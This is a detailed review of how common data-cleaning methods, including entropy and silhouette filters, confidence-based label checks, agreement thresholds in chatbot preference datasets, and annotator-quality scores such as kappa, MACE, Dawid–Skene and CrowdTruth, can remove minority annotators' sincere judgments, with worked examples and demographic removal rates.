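If a team drops every joke with a split vote, nearly all the remaining jokes are ones that no member of the group judged. They are as divisive as the jokes dropped, but their labels are unanimous. The group's share of the judgments on these jokes falls from 20% to 0.1%. If the team also keeps jokes with four-to-one splits, the group's share falls to 12%, and the proportion of jokes labelled "offensive" falls from 5.8% to 0.9%. Dropping whole items therefore preserves each group's share only when the same people judge every item. When items are assigned to annotators at random, as is usual in crowdwork,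 it can change those shares substantially.

Real groups are less united than this. If only 60% of the group objected to the jokes, five annotators would include no objector 53% of the time, so even more of the divisive jokes would look uncontroversial. Adding annotators helps, but slowly. With ten per joke, the chance of including nobody from the group is 11%, and it takes 14 to bring that below 5%.

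### Silhouette coefficients and unusual labels

The silhouette coefficient scores single judgments, and unlike entropy it takes the text into account. A language model first converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For a judgment that gives a text some label, a is the average distance from that text to the other texts with the same label. The team then finds the average distance from the text to the texts under each of the other labels, and b is the smallest of these averages. The score is

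s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the text lies closer to texts with some other label. Mokhberian and colleagues drop the judgments with the lowest scores.

Suppose a tweet about the arrested officers lies at an average distance of 0.6 from texts labelled "fairness", 0.9 from texts labelled "subversion", and farther from texts with any other label. For an annotator who chose "fairness", a is 0.6 and b is 0.9, so the score is 0.3/0.9, or +0.33. For an annotator who chose "subversion", the two values are swapped and the score is −0.33. The second annotator may have read the tweet just as carefully as the first, but the formula doesn't take that into account.

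Group size alone can produce such distances. Suppose 100 tweets about the arrests are each judged by four white annotators, who all choose "fairness", and one Black annotator, who chooses "subversion". Everyone agrees on tweets about other subjects, which add 100 judgments to each of the two labels. Suppose also that any two arrest tweets are 0.4 apart, and that any arrest tweet is 1.4 from any tweet on another subject.

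- "Fairness" has 400 judgments on the arrests and 100 on other subjects, so the average distance from an arrest tweet is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.6.
- "Subversion" has 100 of each, so the average distance is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.9.

A threshold of zero removes all of the Black annotators' judgments on this subject and none of the white annotators'. The two labels are otherwise symmetrical in the example, so if the panels had contained four Black annotators and one white annotator, the threshold would have removed the "fairness" judgments instead.

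A small group's judgments do not always score low. If nobody used "subversion" on any other subject, the texts under that label would all lie close together, at an average distance of 0.4, and the Black annotators' judgments would score +0.33 and the white annotators' −0.33. A small group's judgments score low when it applies a label that other people mostly use for different texts. This is likely with a fixed list of moral labels, because everyone uses those labels for something. The score also compares each judgment with the whole corpus, not with the other judgments on the same item, so filtering by it can remove the majority's label from an item and leave a dissenter's.

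All of this follows from the formula and invented numbers. Mokhberian and colleagues did not report removal rates by demographic group. They do mention the danger and suggest removing fixed shares from each group, but they did not test this.

### The experiments on moral labels

Mokhberian and colleagues tested both scores on three corpora. The first is the Twitter corpus that contains the tweet about the arrests. The second consists of 2,995 news articles in which 557 crowdworkers highlighted 63,958 passages. The third contains 16,123 Reddit comments, each labelled by at least three of five trained annotators.

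They removed growing fractions of each corpus, taking either the items with the highest entropy, the judgments with the lowest silhouette scores, or a random selection of the same size. After each removal they trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to predict the aggregated label, breaking tied votes at random. They trained on 70% of the remaining data, tested on the other 30%, and repeated each run with five random seeds. The random removals provide a baseline, since shrinking a dataset can change a model's performance regardless of which data is removed.

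Random removal never improved performance. Dropping judgments with low silhouette scores raised accuracy and macro-F1 on all three corpora. Dropping high-entropy items clearly helped on the tweets, but gave at most a small gain on the Reddit comments and none on the news articles.

The design of the news corpus explains the last result. Each annotator was randomly assigned one moral foundation per article and highlighted the passages that expressed it. Three annotators looking for care, authority and loyalty might all highlight the same sentence. Its entropy would be log 3, or 1.10, even though they hadn't disagreed and couldn't have chosen another label. Most passages were highlighted by only one person, so their entropy was zero, the same as if everyone had agreed, even if the highlight was a mistake. An entropy filter on this corpus therefore removes passages that several people found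 morally relevant and keeps those that only one person highlighted.

A more serious limitation in all three corpora is that the researchers filtered the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so the same filter also removed items from the test set. Suppose a model labels 80% of undisputed items and 40% of disputed ones correctly, and 30% of items are disputed. Its accuracy is 68%. If the filter removes the disputed items from the test set, the same model's accuracy rises to 80%. Removing items at random would leave it at 68%, so the filter would appear to beat random removal by 12 points even if it did nothing to improve training.

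Silhouette filtering has a similar effect through a different mechanism. It removes judgments that are unusual for their kind of text, which moves the aggregated labels towards the usual label, the one a text classifier can guess most easily. Some of the reported improvement may still come from better training data, but the experiments cannot show how much. They also cannot show whether the filtered models do better on the text they would meet in practice, including disputed posts, or at predicting how any particular group would judge. Testing this would require cleaning only the training set and comparing the models' predictions on an untouched test set with each group's judgments.

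### Scores from a trained model

Instead of comparing labels with each other, a team can train a model on them and look for the labels that the model finds improbable. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, train a model for E passes through the data, called epochs, and average the probability it gives to the recorded label y* of text x:

confidence = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ(y* | x).

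To test whether low confidence indicates mistakes, they flipped 1% of the labels in a dataset of commonsense puzzles. The flipped items moved towards low confidence, and a simple classifier that used only this score could separate them from the rest. They then ran the classifier on the original labels and rechecked 50 of the items it flagged and 50 of those it did not flag. Of the flagged items, 67% were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In a dataset of sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%.

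These results are good evidence that the score finds items worth checking again, but weaker evidence for deleting them, because "mislabelled or ambiguous" covers both label noise and items on which people legitimately differ. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that low confidence often accompanied disagreement between annotators. They also found that difficult items were useful, since a model trained only on the third of the puzzles with the lowest confidence scored 87.2% on a test set from a different source, while one trained on all the puzzles scored 86.0%.

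In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained models on the aggregated labels of three datasets of offensive and hateful posts. The models' confidence in those labels correlated (0.37 to 0.45) with the share of annotators who had chosen them. A filter that drops low-confidence items will therefore tend to drop disputed ones.

They also trained a model to predict each annotator's own label. It was generally less confident about minority opinions than about majority ones, but the reverse was true on items where the first kind of model had given the aggregated label a confidence below 0.5. This reversal comes partly from how they selected the items. Two of the datasets have only two labels, so a confidence below 0.5 in one label means a confidence above 0.5 in the other. Even so, these dissenters labelled the posts as people had labelled similar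 posts elsewhere in the data, which random clicking would not produce. The majority may have mislabelled some of the items.

Jinadu and Ding (2023), in *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets*, make the stronger argument that high loss marks minority opinions on subjective tasks, whereas methods for objective tasks treat it as a sign of error. The loss, −log p, is high when the model gives a label a low probability, and their model has a separate output for each annotator. Their own figures show only a slight tendency in this direction, so neither high loss nor minority opinion is a good stand-in for the other. In a corpus of posts from the social network Gab, 55% of the low-loss judgments matched the majority, compared with 49% of the high-loss ones. In a corpus of emotions in Reddit comments, the figures were 53% and 49%. A likely reason for the weak link is that a model with an output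 for each annotator can learn a person's habits and assign a high probability to their regular dissent.

Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) adds a threshold for each label and works in three steps.

1. The team splits the data into parts, commonly four, and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. This way the model never scores a label that it has already seen.
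2. For each label j, it averages the predicted probability of j over all the items that carry that label. This average is the threshold tⱼ.
3. It flags an item with label i if the model gives some other label j a probability of at least tⱼ. If several labels clear their thresholds, the most probable one counts.

Suppose the thresholds are the average probabilities the model gives to each label: 0.7 for "toxic" among comments labelled "toxic", and 0.8 for "not toxic" among comments labelled "not toxic". If the model gives a comment labelled "toxic" a 0.85 probability of being "not toxic", the comment clears the 0.8 threshold and the team drops it. At 0.75, it would clear neither threshold and the team would keep it.

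Confident learning assumes that every item has a single true label and that the chance of error depends only on that label, not on the item's content. Under the second assumption, annotators would mistake a toxic comment for a harmless one equally often whatever its subject or dialect. Subjective labels violate both assumptions. In their main experiments, Northcutt and colleagues flipped image labels at random, which satisfies both by design. They used an unaltered test set, so the objection about the moral corpora does not apply to their gains in accuracy. Those gains show that confident learning removes random mistakes, but they don't show whether it spares sincere disagreement.

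Even a perfect model would give minority opinions low scores. For jokes that offend only the minority group, a model that has learned exactly how the annotator pool responds gives "offensive" a probability of 0.2. The group's judgments then rank near the bottom on confidence, although neither the model nor the group has made an error. The thresholds used in confident learning offer some protection. If most other items are clear-cut and the threshold for "not offensive" is 0.95, the model's probability of 0.8 falls below it and the judgments are kept. An overconfident model that gives 0.97 instead of 0.8 would exceed the threshold, and the judgments would be removed.

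The best available test of whether these scores can separate noise from variation uses VariErr, the dataset in which four annotators reviewed their own labels. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, counted a label as an error if the people who gave it later rejected all their reasons for it. By this standard, 129 of the 878 distinct labels on the 500 items were errors. The researchers then used several methods to rank the labels from most to least likely to be wrong. Scores based on a model's behaviour during training did much worse than human judges, and worse than GPT-4, a general-purpose language model that assessed the labels. The task was logical inference, on items chosen because people had disagreed about them, so the methods might compare differently on toxicity labels.

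### Why rare cases get low scores

A model has fewer examples of rare patterns to learn from, so its predictions are worse on rare cases even when their labels are right. In *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give this as a reason why correctly labelled examples from underrepresented groups can look like errors. They run confident learning separately for each group.

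An experiment on images shows how strong the effect can be. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) built a filter that removes training examples a model is likely to memorise, to protect the privacy of the people in a dataset. To see which groups the filter affects, they used coloured pictures of handwritten digits, which a model had to sort into even and odd. Most even digits were red and most odd digits were blue, and the researchers varied how many had the other colour. The table gives the share of each group that the filter removed.

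| Share of digits with the rarer colour | Even digits: rarer / usual colour | Odd digits: rarer / usual colour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.7% / 0.7% | 4.1% / 1.0% |
| 5% | 27.6% / 0.3% | 21.4% / 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 100% / 1.2% | 100% / 1.1% |

When blue digits made up 5% of the even digits, they accounted for about four-fifths of the even digits that the filter removed, although every label was correct and colour was unrelated to whether a digit was even. The removal rate rose as the group got smaller, until the filter removed the whole group. Modi and colleagues consider this partly unavoidable, since the examples a model memorises are disproportionately rare ones.

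The comparison with annotation is only an analogy, because the small groups here are of images, not people, and the filter looks for memorised examples rather than wrong labels. However, one score the researchers tried measures how much an example would change the model, which tends to be a lot when the model gives the example's label a low probability. The closest parallel is a set of posts in a dialect that is rare in the dataset. Judgments that only a small group of annotators would give are a looser parallel. Nobody appears to have published comparable removal rates for groups of annotators, so the size of the effect in toxicity or moral data is unknown.

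### Agreement filters in preference data

Many teams that collect preference data on chatbots' answers filter it by how much annotators agree. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators in the United States rated chatbot responses from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness. Three people rated each response, and if their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it. The team then kept only the three ratings that agreed most. Its contractor reviewed every judgment and removed those of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped the responses whose remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the total.

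In total, the team and its contractor excluded about half of the judgments. Agreement on helpfulness, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more heavily, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 through clearer guidelines and the earlier filters, and to 0.791 after the last step. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some differences may have come from personal preference rather than misunderstanding, and say they chose the 2-point threshold as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

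As with any removal of outliers, part of this increase is automatic. On a yes-or-no question, five answers always include at least three that match, so keeping the three that agree most would produce perfect agreement even if all five people had answered by tossing a coin. On a longer scale, agreement still rises, but by less.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) continued the practice in the dataset's successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions compared over 40,000 pairs of responses. Three to five people scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team again kept the three scores closest together and averaged them. It excluded pairs on which even these scores differed by more than 2 points, on the grounds that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important.

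If five people give −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the average is 0, a tie between two camps. The rule keeps 1, 2 and 2, whose average rounds to 2, so the dataset records that the second response is better. The label doesn't show that two of the five people clearly preferred the first. In the earlier example, where a minority group makes up 20% of the pool and sincerely disagrees, the group's answer would survive this rule only when at least three of the five annotators belonged to the group, which happens 5.8% of the time. On all other items, the rule would remove every judgment the group gave.

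A majority vote would also leave these opinions out of the aggregated label, but the individual judgments could be kept. Losing these opinions matters less in these two datasets than it would in a toxicity dataset, because both teams excluded harmful or offensive material and asked mainly about helpfulness. People also disagree about what is helpful, but their disagreements are less obviously related to race, religion or experience of abuse.

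An agreement filter is easier to justify when annotators have to apply a stated standard instead of their own. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because the annotators, a small group of PhD students, could not agree on which output was better. It had removed a further 23% because the criteria for comparison were too vague or too specific. Each remaining comparison came with a written criterion, so a failure to agree more plausibly points to an unclear item or a mistake. But a small group of PhD students is also unlikely to include many of the people who would read the criterion differently. As with the jokes that no member of the minority group judged, the annotators' agreement cannot show how those people would have answered.

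## Removing annotators who disagree with the others

Some teams score each annotator rather than each judgment and remove those who often disagree with the others, as the contractor for HelpSteer2 did. They reason that people who click without reading agree with others less than careful people do. But on subjective tasks, careful annotators with unusual views also agree with others less.

Suppose eleven annotators judge the same 100 comments. Ten read carefully and agree that 30 comments are offensive and 50 are harmless. The other 20 comments offend the two careful annotators who belong to a minority group but not the eight in the majority group. The eleventh annotator is a spammer who labels every comment "not offensive". A good removal criterion would remove only the spammer.

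### Four scores based only on labels

The simplest score compares annotators in pairs. Cohen's kappa for two annotators is

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the share of items on which they gave the same label, and C is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A team averages an annotator's kappas with everyone else and drops the people with the lowest averages. In the example, a majority-group member and a minority-group member agree on 80 comments. They call 30% and 50% of the comments offensive, so C is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. The spam annotator has a kappa of 0 with everyone, because a constant answer matches other people's exactly as often as chance predicts.

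Kappa is calculated without a true label. Low agreement is a fault only if the other annotators are right, so a team that removes people for it is treating the others' answers as the truth. Who looks unreliable then depends on the group sizes. With eight majority-group and two minority-group members, mean kappa is 0.82 for the majority and 0.58 for the minority, but with five of each, everyone except the spam annotator would score 0.70. Passonneau and Carpenter add in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that agreement cannot show which of two annotators is more accurate, and that two people also agree when they make the same mistake.

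Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, took a different approach to errors in patient records. Their model gives each item a hidden true label, and each annotator j a set of error rates θⱼ(k, y), the probability of answering y when the true label is k. If πₖ is how common label k is, the probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to

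πₖ × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …,

with one factor for each annotator's answer. Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case in which two annotators choose label 1 and a third chooses label 2. Label 2 is four times as common, and the first two annotators often answer 1 when the truth is 2. The products are 0.00975 for label 1 and 0.0768 for label 2, so label 2 has a probability of 89% although it lost the vote.

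Neither the true labels nor the error rates are known in advance, so a program estimates them in turns. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, describes the loop:

1. Estimate the most likely label for each item from the annotators' answers.
2. Compute each annotator's error rates against those labels.
3. Re-estimate the labels, taking the error rates into account.
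4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies.

In the example, the estimated labels match the majority group's view, with 30 comments offensive and 70 not. The two minority-group members get an error rate of 29% on the "not offensive" comments (20 of 70), although neither made a slip. Their answers keep some influence if a team uses the model only to combine labels, but lose it entirely if the team removes annotators based on their error rates. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that annotators with a consistent bias can disagree often and still be informative, while the answers of someone who ignores the item cancel out. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) adds biases shared by a demographic group to this kind of model, but still infers one true label per item.

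Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, describe spamming explicitly. In their model, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), annotator j tries to answer an item with probability θⱼ, the competence score, and otherwise spams. Someone who tries always gives the true label. Someone who spams draws an answer from personal habits ξⱼ that are the same for every item. The probability that annotator j gives answer a when the true label is t is therefore

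θⱼ·[a = t] + (1 − θⱼ)·ξⱼ(a),

where [a = t] is 1 if the answer matches the true label and 0 if it does not.

This formula treats every departure from the true label as spam, so the model cannot represent a person who read the comment and reached another view. When fitted to the example without smoothing, it gives the majority-group members a competence of 1, the spam annotator 0 and the minority-group members 0.71. Under the model, 0.71 means that the minority-group members clicked "offensive" on 29% of the comments without reading them.

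Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic and say they made it to keep the model simple. MACE works very well on tasks with settled answers. In three sets of crowdsourced labels on word meanings, logical inference and the order of events, competence scores from the best version of MACE correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with annotators' accuracy against expert answers, while the correlations for mean kappa ranged from 0.13 to 0.80. MACE gives some annotators' answers less weight but removes nobody. Hovy and colleagues warn against dropping annotators for low agreement, because the process has no natural end until one person is left. Other teams have since used competence scores to decide whom to remove. Pei and Jurgens did so for POPQUORN and removed only one annotator.

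CrowdTruth comes closest to allowing for disagreement. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) summarises its annotator quality score as the product of two averages. The first measures how similar an annotator's answers are to everyone else's combined answers. The second measures how similar they are to each other annotator's answers individually, with high-scoring annotators counting for more. Both give less weight to items that annotators disagree on, so dissent on a disputed comment lowers the score less than dissent on a clear one. Because the scores depend on each other, a program recalculates them until they stop changing.

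This reduces the penalty for minority opinions but does not remove it. CrowdTruth measures ambiguity by how much annotators agree, so a comment on which two of eleven people dissent still counts as fairly clear, and in the example its weight falls by only a third. The recalculation also gives the most influence to annotators who already agree with the others.

The table gives the results for all eleven people. The CrowdTruth scores come from a first pass in which every annotator counts equally.

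| Score | Majority group (8) | Minority group (2) | Spam annotator (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean kappa | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Answers that match the Dawid–Skene labels | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| MACE competence | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 |
| CrowdTruth quality | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

The spam annotator ranks last on all four scores. Removing only the lowest-ranked annotator is therefore the right choice, but a team that removes the lowest three loses the whole minority group.

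The order in which annotators are removed also depends on the mix of comments. If only 10 comments offended everyone and 70 offended nobody, the spam annotator would match 90% of the Dawid–Skene labels, while the two minority-group members would still match only 80%. The CrowdTruth scores would be 0.80 for the spam annotator and 0.75 for the minority-group members. Filtering by either measure would then remove the minority-group members first, even though their labels are sincere. Kappa and MACE would still rank the spam annotator lowest.

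### Tests on known spam annotators

To test such scores on real people, Fleisig and colleagues needed datasets whose builders had kept the answers of annotators they classed as spam. Two of the 22 datasets they considered qualified. One is DICES-350, in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations on a three-point scale. Its builders marked 19 people as spam. The other is a survey in which 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their work on a seven-point scale. Its builders marked 40 people as spam.

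Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by mean kappa, MACE competence, CrowdTruth quality or a random number, and removed more and more of those at the bottom. They did not test the Dawid–Skene model. At each step they checked how many people the filter had classified correctly, counting everyone removed as a spam annotator and everyone kept as genuine. If a filter on DICES-350 removes k people, of whom s are spam annotators, its accuracy is

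(104 + 2s − k) / 123.

Removing nobody already gives 104/123, or 85%. Accuracy rises above this baseline only when more than half of the people removed are spam annotators.

On the survey, accuracy never rose above its baseline of 81%, so at least half of the people removed at every cut-off were genuine. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE beat the baseline until they had removed about 10% of annotators, while CrowdTruth soon fell below it, as random removal did. The best results came when kappa or MACE removed 2% to 4% of annotators, which is at most five people. Even if all five were spam annotators, 14 of the 19 spam annotators remained in the data.

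Accuracy treats losing a genuine annotator and keeping a spam annotator as equally bad. A team that fears spam more might accept a filter that fails the accuracy test, so Fleisig and colleagues also measured how removal changed the labels. They measured the standard deviation of all labels together and the entropy of each item's labels, averaged over items. Mean absolute error measures the gap between an item's average rating after filtering and its average among the genuine annotators. KL divergence compares the full distribution of labels on an item after filtering with the genuine annotators' distribution.

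| Measure | DICES-350 | Survey of crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Generally falls, fastest with CrowdTruth | Generally falls, fastest with CrowdTruth |
| Standard deviation | Falls with CrowdTruth but not with kappa or MACE | Falls with all three, most with CrowdTruth |
| Mean absolute error | Eventually rises, much faster with CrowdTruth | Changes little below 5% removed, then rises |
| KL divergence | Fluctuates widely between methods | Steady at first, then rises |

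Removing people who click at random should also lower entropy, so lower entropy is not harmful in itself. The mean absolute error is stronger evidence because it compares the filtered data with what the genuine annotators said. It can still miss some losses, since a filter that removed equal numbers of unusually harsh and unusually lenient annotators could leave every average unchanged.

Fleisig and colleagues advise teams to remove fewer than 5% of annotators on the basis of their labels. This advice is based on two datasets and 59 people marked as spam annotators, and the right limit for another dataset depends on how many spam annotators it contains and how they behave. The 5% figure is less certain than the general finding that, after the first few people, these filters increasingly remove genuine annotators.

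### Fixed answers and random answers

The variety in each person's answers, measured as entropy, helps explain why the filters miss most spam annotators. On both datasets, most spam annotators fell within the normal range of genuine annotators on entropy, MACE scores and CrowdTruth scores. The few who stood out, mostly on DICES-350, had unusually low entropy because they gave nearly the same answer every time. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that identifiable spam annotators answer less randomly than genuine ones, whereas agreement-based filters work best on people who answer more randomly.

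Part of this finding follows from how the DICES team defined spam. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists suspiciously fast work and giving every conversation the same label among the reasons for removing someone. A person removed for the second reason has an entropy of zero by definition. Someone who clicked at random but at a normal pace might have gone unnoticed and been counted as a "genuine" annotator. The finding accurately describes the people this team caught, but it may understate how many spam annotators answer at random.

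Fleisig and colleagues also simulated both kinds of behaviour. When the simulated spam annotators answered at random, all three scores identified them well on both datasets. When they always gave the dataset's most common answer, MACE found all of them on DICES-350 but failed on the survey, and the other two scores failed on both datasets. The same answer was the most common one for most of the survey's questions, so MACE treated it as correct and gave high competence scores to the annotators who always chose it.

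Kappa and CrowdTruth failed on fixed answers in both datasets. Fleisig and colleagues attribute this to the high agreement a popular answer gets. That explanation fits CrowdTruth and matches the second version of the example, but it fits kappa less well, because a constant answer has a kappa of zero with anyone whose answers vary. Kappa's failure may instead come from the simulation. Its spam annotators all gave the same answer, so for any two of them A and C both equal 1 and kappa is 0/0. Their average scores then depend on how the software treats an undefined number. With real spam annotators on DICES-350, kappa did about as well as MACE.

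Since labels alone identify so few spam annotators, Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding other signals, such as working time and test questions with known answers. They caution that the spam labels they used came from the datasets' builders, not from annotators who admitted to spamming. If a builder had wrongly marked a sincere dissenter as a spammer, the evaluation would have counted removing that person as correct.

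### Evidence that dissenters had read the text

MACE assumes that an annotator who departs from the true label gave an answer unrelated to the item. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) present evidence against this in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, using HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. For posts on which annotators were split between "hate speech" and "offensive", Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between two people's highlights by dividing the number of words both had marked by the number either had marked.

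Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 58% had an overlap above 0.5 in the words they marked, and some had marked exactly the same words. Their average overlap was 0.59, about the same as for pairs who chose the same label (0.57). People who answered without reading would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so most of these annotators probably drew the line between offence and hatred in different places. However, many hateful posts contain an obvious slur that even a hurried reader would mark, which weakens the test. The test also leaves out disputes over whether a post was harmful at all. HateXplain has no data on annotators' backgrounds, so the differences in threshold could be social or purely personal.

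Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, had an expert examine 100 disputed posts from each of two datasets on sexism. In the tweet dataset, the expert judged 69% of the disagreements to be valid differences of opinion. Common causes included compliments, such as comparing women to delicate flowers, and the casual use of gendered slurs. The expert counted a disagreement as valid if they could think of a justification for the label, which is a looser standard than asking the annotators whether they stand by it.

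In the other dataset, annotators sorted sexist posts into eleven categories. Pandya and colleagues compared the majority's label for each post with the label that the fewest annotators chose. Five categories that they consider hard to recognise, including threats, backhanded compliments and dehumanising remarks, made up 26% of the least-chosen labels but 11% of the majority labels. An annotator who is good at spotting subtle sexism may therefore disagree with the others often and score poorly. Careless annotators would also produce some of this difference, because they choose rare categories more often than the majority does.

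Both studies concern single disagreements, but an annotator's score depends on how often that person disagrees. Frequent disagreement could come from firm views or from persistent carelessness. Neither study connects the minority opinions it examines with minority groups.

### Whose scores are lower

Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021) directly compared demographic groups in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*. They used a dataset in which 1,481 people judged the sentiment of 14,071 texts, and reduced the five-point answers to positive or not. For each annotator, they computed Cohen's kappa between that person's labels and the majority labels for the same texts. Around a third of the annotators had very low agreement with the majority.

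White annotators had a mean kappa of 0.42 (standard deviation 0.26) and Black annotators 0.37 (0.27), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Men and women did not differ significantly, nor did moderates (mean 0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38).

The racial gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the two groups' scores overlap almost completely. The gap may also be less certain than the p-value suggests. The degrees of freedom reported for the overall test of racial differences imply 2,390 observations, far more than the number of annotators. If some people entered the analysis more than once, the true p-value is higher.

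Even a small gap in average scores can produce a noticeable gap in removal rates, because a filter removes only the lowest scorers. The next table gives a hypothetical illustration. It assumes that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the reported means and standard deviations, and that a team removes everyone below a single cut-off. For example, a cut-off of 0.087 is 1.28 standard deviations below white annotators' average and 1.05 below Black annotators' average.

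| White annotators removed | Black annotators removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.7% | 1.8 |
| 5% | 8.1% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 14.7% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 37.5% | 1.2 |

The ratio is highest when the team removes the fewest people, but the difference in percentage points grows as the team removes more. Keeping removal under 5%, as Fleisig and colleagues advise for other reasons, would limit how many Black annotators a team loses but would not make the removal rates equal.

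These figures are sensitive to the inputs. If the p-value is right, the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.1, and a cut-off that removed 10% of white annotators would remove between 11% and 19% of Black annotators. Real scores may also not follow a normal distribution at the low end, where the cut-off falls. Each person judged only about 40 texts, so a single kappa is uncertain by roughly 0.15, and chance would determine which side of the cut-off many people fall on.

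The task was sentiment, and the ranking of groups can change on another task. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) studied chatbot safety, measuring how well each group in DICES-350 agreed with everyone outside it. They used a measure related to Krippendorff's alpha and analysed the 104 annotators who remained after spam annotators were removed. They tested for significance by shuffling demographic profiles among the annotators, which accounts for repeated judgments by the same person.

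White annotators agreed least with the rest (0.159) and Latine annotators most (0.189), with Black annotators in between (0.181). Among groups defined by both race and gender, Asian women (0.134) and white women (0.152) had unusually low agreement, and Latine women (0.199) had unusually high agreement. Of these differences, only that for Latine women remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Filtering these data by agreement would probably put white annotators at slightly greater risk of removal than Black annotators, the reverse of the result for sentiment.

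In the same study's offensiveness ratings from eight world regions, annotators from the Sinosphere (0.087) and the Indian cultural sphere (0.099) agreed least with people from elsewhere. The other regions scored 0.10 to 0.11. If annotators come from many countries, an agreement filter could therefore remove people by region more than by any attribute that American studies usually record.

The choice of agreement score matters as well as the task. When Aroyo and colleagues compared agreement within each racial group in DICES-350, Latine annotators agreed with one another most on a chance-corrected measure, but white annotators agreed most when the measure was the share of people who chose the most popular answer. White men in particular chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Correcting for chance gives matching answers less weight when one answer is very common, so filters that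 use different scores could rank the same groups differently.

### Removal rates by group

No published study appears to have counted how many annotators from each demographic group are removed by filters based on kappa, Dawid–Skene error rates, MACE or CrowdTruth. Fleisig and colleagues measured lost variation across all annotators together. The count would be easy to make for DICES-350, since the dataset includes each person's answers, demographics and spam label.

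Some removal rates are known for criteria other than disagreement. In *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), annotators could answer that they did not understand a comment, and such answers usually drop out of a dataset. Women gave this answer for 5% of comments and men for 3%. People aged 50 or over gave it for 5% and younger people for 4%. By region, the rate ranged from 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa to 6% in North America, Oceania and Western Europe. Dropping these answers removes women's judgments at more than one and a half times the rate of men's, although the gaps between groups are small in percentage points.

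The closest figures on removing whole annotators come from the DICES team's check for spam. Aroyo and colleagues report the make-up of the pool before and after they removed 19 people, and subtracting one from the other gives the removal rates.

| Group | Annotators before | Removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
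| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |

The removal rates for Black and white annotators differ by about one person, which is no evidence of a real difference. The gap between men and women is larger. If gender were unrelated to removal, a gap this large would occur only about 4% of the time, but one such result is unsurprising when several attributes are compared. The team checked for speed and repeated answers, not agreement with others, so these rates don't show how an agreement filter would affect each group. They also don't show whether the men worked less carefully or the check mistook some fast, consistent annotators for spammers.

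## Removing annotators who fail attention checks or show other signs of carelessness

A team can also look for careless annotators without comparing their labels with anyone else's. It can include questions that tell annotators which answer to give, time the work, repeat items to check for consistency, or ask annotators to explain their labels. Someone who is alone in finding a joke offensive can pass all of these checks, whereas a score based on agreement would count that opinion against them. But passing also depends on schooling, reading speed and fluency, which differ between groups. Most research on who fails these checks comes from surveys, so it may not fully apply to annotators.

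### What each check can detect

| Evidence | Whom it catches | Who passes anyway | Careful people it can flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed-response item | People who click without reading | Lucky guessers, people who read but answer dishonestly | People who find the instruction pointless |
| Test question with a known answer | People who did not read or understand the task | People who are careless only on harder items | Anyone who disagrees with the "known" answer |
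| Completion time | People too fast to have read the text | Slow or distracted clickers | Fast readers |
| Repeated items | Random clickers | Anyone who always gives the same answer | People who are undecided or change their minds |
| Explanations | People with no reason that fits the item | People who invent a reason afterwards | People who write poorly in the language |

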